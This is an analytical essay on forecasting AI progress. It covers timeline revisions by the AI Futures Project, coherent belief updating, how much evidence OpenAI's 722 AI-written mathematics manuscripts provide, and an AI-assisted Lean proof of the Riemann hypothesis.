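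The scenario has coding fully automated around January 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing those 21 months by the actual pace, as a fraction of the scenario's, gives a revised date. Full automation would take 32 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, arriving in late 2027, and 28 months at 75%, arriving in mid-2027. The whole range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March 2027 (at 90%) to October 2027 (at 70%). These dates assume a constant pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

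The result depends about as much on the averaging method as on the data. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the second method gives more weight to categories with many predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages, which made their scenario look worse.

Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is good evidence against theories that AI would stall in 2025. It can't confirm the scenario's most distinctive claim, that automated research will set off an intelligence explosion, because simply extending existing trends would have produced much the same forecast for the first 16 months. It also doesn't settle how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide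 to human-level AI. Naam found that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from messier tasks, but a grade based largely on benchmarks, revenue and data centres would not reflect it.

An average also obscures uplift, AI's contribution to the speed of research, which drives the intelligence explosion in the scenario. In February, by the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI Futures Project explained that it had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, so uplift was most of a year behind the scenario. By November, the team thought uplift was five months ahead, which a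 forecast based on a constant pace of 75% would not have predicted.

The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. It predicted a consolidated Chinese AI project in mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of one. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, where the technical predictions held up and most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Accurate technical predictions are therefore little reason to trust either scenario's predictions about governments.

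### The November revision

The largest change came within three months of the August update, in response to METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

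In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Everyone on the team now expected one in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Most of this change came from new data, and METR's report was the largest single influence.

The AI Futures Project ran its existing model many times and kept only the simulated histories that matched the reported speed-up. This method, which applies Bayes' rule by simulation, gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The median moved later when the project also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because histories that match both figures grow more slowly than most of those selected on the November figure alone. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.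 The project used its judgement to combine all these results into a final forecast.

Filtering gives the right answer only if the model is right, and a result this improbable is evidence against the model. Suppose the team was 90% confident in the model, which gave the November result a probability of 4%, and put the other 10% on an account of AI progress that gave it 30%. The result would cut their confidence in the model to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.030), or 55%. The surviving histories also come from a part of the model that its builders had little reason to examine before. METR's figure was itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so conditioning on exactly 1.7 makes the result look more certain than it is. Lifland and colleagues later looked for reasons why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

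In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research, not about what comes afterwards. Many people with long timelines think the later step is the hard part, because AI will still need data from fields where data are slow to collect. A sceptic might give a superhuman AI researcher only a one in ten chance of leading to TED-AI before 2028. If the report raises her probability of the researcher from 20% to 60%, her probability of TED-AI rises only from 2% to 6%. The AI Futures Project's model treats the second step as more of the same research, so the report moves its forecasts for both the researcher and TED-AI a long way.

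Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, has nearly the opposite complaint. He agrees with the direction of the updates but thinks many people should have updated earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, and he asks what anyone had expected METR to find. If the forecasters had expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts, they should have moved their dates before it reported.

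### When a change of mind is predictable

Mowshowitz's complaint relies on the same averaging rule that Christiano's announced updates on the Olympiad followed. If a forecaster expects next month's news to raise her probability from 40% to 50% on average, she should say 50% now.

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the direction of a change can be quite predictable under this rule, which is commonly misread as ruling that out. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. But she can't coherently expect it to change in one direction on average, because the unlikely fall of 99 points balances the likely rise of one.

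People should give at most a 1/x chance to their own probability estimate ever growing x-fold. For example, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith suspects that many people break this limit because a future system doesn't feel real until they can use it. He had done so himself, giving a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Those figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI did arrive, and he realised that he would be much more worried than that when faced with it.

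People with some views should expect to become more worried, but only within limits. In an example from Katja Grace, a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A sign will appear further down the river only if there is no waterfall. Most likely the passengers will see no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. A passenger who then jumps to 50% has learned nothing to justify it. Carlsmith still thinks that people should give up their old number if it was wrong, and just say "oops".

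In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to be towards somewhat earlier dates, which it was. This expectation was coherent if he thought that his probability of reaching some milestone by a given date had, say, an 80% chance of rising from 40% to 45% and a 20% chance of falling to 20%. But if he expected his forecast to move earlier on average, he should have published the earlier date at once. He gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell which was the case.

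The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved a rule in 2021 that allows a test without anyone's stated expectations. Let pₜ be the probability a forecaster gives to some fixed event at time t. If she is coherent, then by any later time T

E[Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

The left side is the expected movement of her beliefs. The quantity p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because she expects p to stay the same on average, each expected squared change equals the expected rise in p². For the same reason, that rise equals the expected fall in p − p², or p(1 − p).

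A forecaster who starts at 50% has an uncertainty, p(1 − p), of 0.25. A first piece of news moves her to 80% or 20% with equal chances. The squared change is 0.3² = 0.09 in both cases, and her uncertainty falls by that amount to 0.16. When she learns the answer from 80%, she rises 20 points with probability 0.8 or falls 80 points with probability 0.2, so the expected squared change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The expected total is 0.25, however many steps the news comes in. If a forecaster instead goes from 50% to 70%, then to 30% and back to 70%, her squared changes add up to 0.36, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.04. One such path can be bad luck, but the same excess over many questions would mean that she overreacts to news.

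The rule doesn't apply directly to a median date, because a median isn't an average and can drift predictably. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always 6.6 years. Each year there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the median date moves a year later even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Squared changes in years also have no fixed limit like the 0.25. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its uncertainty about the date should shrink on average, but could easily grow if timelines lengthened, because the probability would spread over more years.

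This drift can excuse some of the later dates given in 2025, but not Lifland's record before that. His median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Either AI kept surprising him or he updated too little each time.

One fixed event, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, allows a rough test of these changes. With Lifland's parameters, the original model gave it a probability of about 55% and the corrected model 30%. The December model gave 9% for arrival before the old model's median date, so perhaps 10% by the end of 2027. In November the team thought it likely that AI would take over all AI research in 2027, which implies a probability of at least 50% for the coder. The squared changes add up to 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.26, and the uncertainty is no lower than at the start.

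That is a lot of movement, but it is weak evidence of overreaction. It comes from a single series of forecasts, which combines model outputs that Lifland never fully believed with a later forecast by the whole team. About 0.10 of that movement came from fixing bugs and rebuilding the model, whereas Augenblick and Rabin's rule describes someone who learns from news. The team also changed the milestone from one update to the next, and from August made its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown. A quarterly probability for one unchanged event would test for overreaction much better than any of the medians.

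## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, whereas the news that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to update had come one report at a time. A single unreleased model wrote all the manuscripts, which solve or advance 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. A forecaster has to decide whether to count these results as 372 pieces of evidence about AI progress or as something closer to one.

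### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. By their figures, the model fully solved about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) and special cases of about 100 more (27%).

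Two results came from outside the standard procedure. One, an October paper, proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which an AI proved in full six weeks later, states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The other result proves the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects.

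About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 42% with a complete certificate. Some of the code covers less than the paper does. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

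OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawals are therefore evidence of one mistake. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

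### Why the tenth success is hardly news

Suppose a model solves each problem on some list with the same probability θ, and that the attempts are independent once θ is fixed. Here θ, the success rate, stands for the model's *underlying ability*. A forecaster who has no idea what θ is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her probability of ten successes in ten attempts is then the average of θ¹⁰:

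∫₀¹ θ¹⁰ dθ = 1/11

If she instead treated the attempts as flips of a fair coin, she would get (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Both calculations give the first success a probability of 1/2. They differ afterwards because a coin has a fixed chance of heads, whereas each success by the model suggests that θ is high. After n successes in n attempts, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. The chain rule multiplies these conditional probabilities:

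1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

By the time the model has solved nine problems, the forecaster expects it to solve the tenth with probability 10/11.

The same model shows how quickly further successes become less useful for distinguishing between two theories. Suppose θ has probability density 2(1 − θ) under a gradual theory, which favours low success rates, and 2θ under a fast theory, which favours high ones. Someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely has the same uniform belief about θ as the forecaster above. A run of n successes has probability 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) under the gradual theory and 2/(n + 2) under the fast one, so the likelihood ratio is n + 1 in favour of the fast theory.

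| Successes in a row | Ratio, fast to gradual | Bits added by the last success | Ratio if counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.58 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.14 | 1,024 |

Ten successes raise the fast theory from 50% to 92%. Counting them as independent would raise it to 99.9%.

### What 4,000 attempts measure

Nobody expected an AI to solve half of a list of open research problems, so more realistic theories would assign most of their probability to low success rates. Suppose that under both theories the probability falls exponentially as the success rate rises, with an average rate of 2% under the gradual theory and 10% under the fast one. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. The table compares that result with smaller trials that have about the same success rate.

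| Attempts | Successes | Ratio, fast to gradual | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | about 4 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 37 | about 7 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 372 | about 8 | 3.0 |

The ratio levels off because a few hundred attempts are enough to fix the success rate fairly precisely. After that, the ratio depends only on how probable each theory had made a rate of about 9%, which more attempts can't change. Forty problems would have given a forecaster nearly two thirds of the evidence she got from 4,000. If she instead took 2% and 10% as exact rates and multiplied the ratios for all 4,000 attempts, she would get more than 400 bits in favour of the fast theory. The levelling off is the same kind of limit that the formula for correlated errors put on the evidence from the MATH and MMLU misses.

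For judging how good AI is at proving theorems in general, the release is therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to 372. Some of that evidence was also not new, as Epoch AI had argued about the Olympiad gold. The same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, so people should have done much of their updating then.

The results also depend on one another, which a shared success rate doesn't account for. The proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other results in the release. Four other papers cite the one on the zeta function. Two papers prove versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space a needle needs to point in every direction, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes. A forecaster who counts such results separately may count one new idea several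 times.

But the remaining results do allow some measurements that the first few couldn't, such as a precise success rate. If the problems were independent, the rate's standard error would be about half a percentage point after 4,000 attempts, compared with nine points after ten. That precision hardly affects the choice between the two theories above, but it helps forecast how many problems the next model will solve.

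The breadth of the results also matters. Several successes in combinatorics are strong evidence about the next combinatorics problem but weaker evidence about one in geometry, since a model's ability can differ between fields. From his own field alone, theoretical computer science, Aaronson (2026) picks out results in *The Mathocalypse* on the limits of approximate optimisation, whether algorithms that use little memory need randomness, faster multiplication of whole numbers, and quantum computing.

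Breadth is strong evidence against any theory that predicted a narrow ability. In May 2026 an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős attracted a lot of attention. A sceptic could reasonably have supposed that AI does well when it can search for a counterexample and badly when it has to prove a general statement. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples. Even after seeing the disproof, the sceptic would have thought hundreds of general results unlikely, so October was a much bigger surprise to them than to someone who already believed AI had a general talent for mathematics.

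The model's failures could show which kinds of problem are hard for it. A problem's fame seems to be a poor guide to this. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics, which is at least 18% of those it attempted and twice its overall rate. However, OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems, and importance isn't the same as difficulty. A forecaster would learn more about the model's limits from a breakdown of the other 3,600 or so problems by field and type of statement than from another hundred successes.

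The 9% also comes from a run that used little compute. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about the zeta function result to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing. If so, the model can solve some problems with more compute that it doesn't solve from a single prompt.

### Ten successes out of how many?

OpenAI's earlier release left out the number of attempts, so readers could not calculate a success rate. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many others it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A rumour relayed by theHigherGeometer put the number of problems at around 500, which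 would imply a success rate of 2%.

A reader who sees only the ten successes knows that the model solved at least ten of the unknown number of problems it tried, but might reason as if it had solved ten out of ten. Suppose the model's success rate is exactly 1% under one theory and 5% under another.

| Problems tried | Chance of ten or more at 1% | Chance of ten or more at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
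| 100 | 0.000008% | 2.8% | about 370,000 |
| 500 | 3.1% | almost 100% | about 32 |
| 2,000 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 1.005 |

Depending on the number of attempts, the same announcement could be overwhelming evidence for the higher rate or practically none. A reader who doesn't know that number has to average over the possibilities, and the last row is plausible for a company that has the resources to try 2,000 problems. Even a weak model will produce ten impressive results if its developer tries enough problems and publishes only the successes.

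Leaving out failures also makes success look cheaper than it was. If the failed attempts in October cost about as much as the successful ones, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts per problem it solved or advanced. Leech and colleagues' range of $100 to $1,000 then becomes about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. If the August rumour was right, each of those ten results could have cost OpenAI up to $100,000.

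Comparing two releases requires knowing how hard the problems were, as well as how many were attempted. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI announced a 45% success rate before October. A fall from 45% to 9% would be alarming if the problems were equally hard, but a company can get almost any rate by choosing easier or harder problems. For the same reason, a rise from the rumoured 2% in August to 9% in October doesn't reliably measure two months' progress.

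Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's earlier research results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One success is enough to refute the claim that it can't, however many attempts it took. The number of attempts matters for claims about how often a model succeeds, how much success costs and how fast the success rate is rising.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the list first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, so every failure is counted and models can be compared on the same test. Constantin reports that a week before the October release, the mathematicians who advise OpenAI asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.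 OpenAI published average costs and the number of attempts, but prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### Many records from one model

The same reasoning applies to the records that a new model often sets on many benchmarks on the day it comes out. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks' rankings, where 1 means the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So anyone who learned that a model had the top score in mathematics could have guessed that it would do well in coding too.

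These figures probably overstate how much one record implies about another. Newer models are usually better at everything, so two benchmarks will rank models similarly if the models span many years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one.

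A forecaster already knows when a model came out. What she needs is the correlation that remains between models released at about the same time, which statisticians call a *partial correlation*. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of d with the release date, the partial correlation is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r = 0.73, this is 0.58 if d is 0.6, but only 0.25 if d is 0.8. If a model beats its forecast on ten benchmarks and the forecast errors are correlated to the same degree, the ten surprises would count as about 1.6 independent ones when d is 0.6 and 3.1 when d is 0.8, compared with 1.3 if the forecaster used 0.73 unadjusted. All three counts are far below ten, but the shared release dates could make the correction more than twice as severe as it should be.

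Epoch AI also warns that it had few observations and that the choice of which models to test may bias them. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with that few, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on the difference between 0.68 and 0.79. The typical benchmark's correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

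### What people concluded in October

Many mathematicians treated the release as historic. Aaronson called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history, and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the release "arguably the most earth-shattering event" in that history. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, described 722 papers that each solved a famous open problem, but the model fully solved only about a third that many. Both were mostly judging the release's importance to mathematics, where each new theorem has value of its own. Aaronson could be right about that even if forecasters learned very little about AI from the last 300 results. Aaronson also pointed out that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs.

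*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) drew the more general conclusion that, although reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, AI had clearly become "remarkably good at proving theorems". This claim about an underlying ability is the one the evidence supports best, and the support would have been nearly as strong if OpenAI had published a random tenth of its attempts.

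Gary Marcus thought the release revealed almost nothing, and complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI had said how many problems the model attempted, which implies that it made no publishable progress on about 91% of them. He made a much better objection when he wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't generalize beyond fields where a computer can check the answers. Either kind of model could have produced all 372 results, so only results on work that a computer can't check would help to decide between the two explanations.

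The zeta function result divided opinion about what would come next. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who shared that view had a reason to expect the full proof much sooner. But *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that later in October, Terence Tao suggested the full proof might take until 2050.

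## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. This means that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of its expected value, about as close as if each whole number x were prime with independent probability 1/ln x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

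Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Volunteers had checked it by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That version also passed the checks.

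### What the proof took from October

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the argument descends from a method Stepanov used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, for curves over finite number systems. To bound the number N of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at all of them. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes m times at every point, then N ≤ D/m, and a high multiplicity m gives a tight bound. But mathematicians recognise multiplicity by taking derivatives, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number.

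Alpöge's own timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. One of the arguments looked to him like Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Forecasters had no reason to single out the result it proved, because another result in the release was strictly stronger. Alpöge and Claude first worked in a simplified setting, then switched on 20 October to a weighted sum over the primes. They still needed a substitute for multiplicity, and Claude suggested a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity, and the chain has about √X lifts for a sum up to X. The timeline ends on 16 November with a proof of the hypothesis and of its generalised form for a related family of functions.

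October therefore supplied the starting idea, but not the substitute for multiplicity. The rest came from a large body of existing mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had improved a related result along the way. Scientific American wrote then that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. By November, Claude had OpenAI's idea to build on and an expert steering the work. The improvement since August could have come from the idea, the expert or a change in Claude's own ability, and nobody has repeated the August attempt with only one of these changed.

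The October result helped to cause the November one, so a forecaster who counts them as two separate demonstrations of mathematical ability is counting some of the same mathematics twice. She could learn only from the November result that an expert and an AI could get from one published argument to the full hypothesis in 41 days.

### Forecasts before the proof

About a year before the proof, the forecast on a Metaculus question with only 21 forecasters was that a proof would come in December 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the site's projection was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the announcement. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,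 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

OpenAI's October proof of the 7/8 bound had already weakened the main reason for expecting a long wait. Williams quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof of the full hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Tao still suggested 2050 in October. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls the October proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", which sounds a lot like the new connection Tao had in mind. Maksym Radziwiłł says in the same article that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the 7/8 bound.

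Someone who considered all this should have expected a proof within years rather than decades. Little of it suggested a proof within six weeks, since a bound that has come down to 7/8 can get stuck anywhere above 1/2. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on the eve of the announcement at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

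If the chance of a proof is the same every year and the median wait is m years, the probability of a proof within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The table gives this probability for the 45 days between OpenAI's release and Alpöge's, and for five years.

| Median date, as of 6 October | Median wait | Chance within 45 days | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 (Tao) | 24 years | 0.4% | 13% |
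| 2035 (Metaculus) | 9 years | 0.9% | 32% |
| 2029 | 3 years | 3% | 69% |
| 2027 | 1 year | 8% | 97% |

Suppose that a forecaster who fully updated on October's news would have expected a proof in 2029. She already thought a proof within five years more likely than not, so the proof itself should not have surprised her much. The date was still a surprise, because she gave only a 3% chance to a proof that early. Someone who expected a proof in 2027 gave it 2.9 times the probability, a difference of 1.5 bits. Someone who still expected it in 2050 did 4.5 bits worse than the 2027 forecaster, so about a third of that person's update was new in November, and the other two thirds should have been made in October. If AI is improving, the chance of a proof starts below its average and rises, so the real probabilities for the first 45 days were lower than the table shows and the date was more surprising.

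The Metaculus figure also needs correcting. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, and assumes the real projection was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. If half the entries dated from July and had a median of 2045, they would imply a 28% chance of a proof by 2035, assuming the chance is the same each year. For the combined figure to reach 50%, the forecasters with current entries must have given a proof by 2035 a 72% chance, which implies a median wait of about five years. Even they would have given less than a 2% chance to a proof within 45 days. Stale entries can therefore explain a few years of the error, but not why almost everyone missed the date.

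Claude's own forecast was worse. When asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At a constant rate, 0.05% in 40 days means a median wait of about 150 years, and 0.5% means about 15, so Claude's upper limit would have ruled out even the Metaculus date. When told of the proof, Claude said its biggest mistake was ignoring the evidence in the question itself. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a 167-year-old problem unless something has happened.

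### A stronger AI or an easier problem

Some people responded that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis sooner than expected, perhaps it was easier to prove than expected. This is the Duhem problem again, because the forecasts rested on one assumption about AI and another about mathematics, and either could be wrong.

If the hypothesis is proved, evidence for one explanation makes the other less likely, even if the two are independent beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to AI being much stronger than she thought, and 0.1 to the problem being much easier. She treats these as independent and expects a proof in 2026 only if at least one of them is true, which she thinks would be sufficient.

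| AI stronger? | Problem easier? | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| No | No | 0.81 | 0 |

The proof had a prior probability of 0.19, so the probability of each explanation rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If she then learns that the problem was easier, the proof was certain whatever the AI's strength. It is no longer evidence about AI, and the probability of a stronger AI drops back to 0.1. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

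On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. If the draft were sound, one person could have solved the problem without AI in 2026, and AI would get less of the credit. But Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

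The rewriting of Alpöge's proof is weaker support than it looks. Cutting it from 17 million lines to 76,000 shows that the original was bloated, and the short version is much smaller than Mathlib, which has over two million lines. But a short proof can be very hard to find, and Claude helped with the shortening, so the speed of the rewriting is also evidence about AI.

Explaining away works fully only if an easier problem would have been enough by itself. Suppose instead that an AI of the expected strength had just a one in ten chance even at an easier problem, while a stronger AI had a nine in ten chance. Learning that the problem was easier then leaves the probability of a stronger AI at

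0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and hardly anything has been explained away. Anyone who wants to dismiss the proof on these grounds has to argue that the hypothesis was easy enough for the AI they already expected. That is a lot to claim about a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years.

In a reply quoted by Häggström, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier to prove than expected, and drew the alarming conclusion that radically more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. His argument depends on why people misjudged the difficulty. If the 0.1 probability for "easier" is split evenly between a mistake about this one problem and a general habit of overrating hard problems, the proof raises the probability of the general habit from 0.05 to 0.26. Learning for certain that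 the problem was easier raises it to 0.5. This explanation of the proof therefore lowers the estimate of how capable AI is, but raises the estimate of what AI could achieve at that level of capability.

The even split is generous to Soares, though. Mathematicians thought the hypothesis was hard because generations of them had failed to prove it. Researchers have spent far less time looking for better AI algorithms, and they find some every year, so their sense of what remains to be found rests on a different kind of evidence and needn't contain the same error.

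### A milestone named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who won the Olympiad bet, thinks the Riemann hypothesis differs from the problems AI had solved before. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people could reasonably ask whether those were famous problems that happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem most often named beforehand as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

Suppose there are 20 famous open problems. A weak AI has a 5% chance of solving each one and a strong AI has a 50% chance, independently. The weak AI still has a 64% chance of solving at least one, so "AI solves a famous problem" favours the strong AI by a factor of only 1.6, which is less than one bit of evidence. If everyone had agreed on a single problem in advance, its solution would favour the strong AI by a factor of 10, which is more than three bits.

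Some people did name a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. In 2024, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. Yudkowsky had also called it a dangerous threshold before the proof. However, people can misremember how much agreement there was. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, then found that Alexander had written about a different problem, P versus NP. If people would have hailed a solution to either problem as the predicted warning, the weak AI had two chances, and the factor falls from 10 to 7.7, which is still much better than 1.6.

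The people who named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone never specified what would count, whereas Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky specified time limits, grading and what counted as an AI. Sutherland spoke of an AI that can prove the hypothesis, and it's unclear whether an AI that worked for months with a first-rate number theorist qualifies. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that it doesn't, because current AI couldn't have done it alone. Most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, so the November proof is weaker evidence about unaided AI than the fame of the problem suggests. But Marcus goes too far in adding that he has heard of no new techniques in the proof, since Alpöge had described one, the long chain of theta lifts, and credited it to Claude. Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced"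 him near the end.

Naming a milestone in advance also doesn't show that people understood what reaching it would take. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing result that didn't carry over to much else. He thinks the same will happen here because, much as he argued in October, few other fields have anything like Lean and Mathlib. Williams considers a similar possibility, in which AI solves the toughest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

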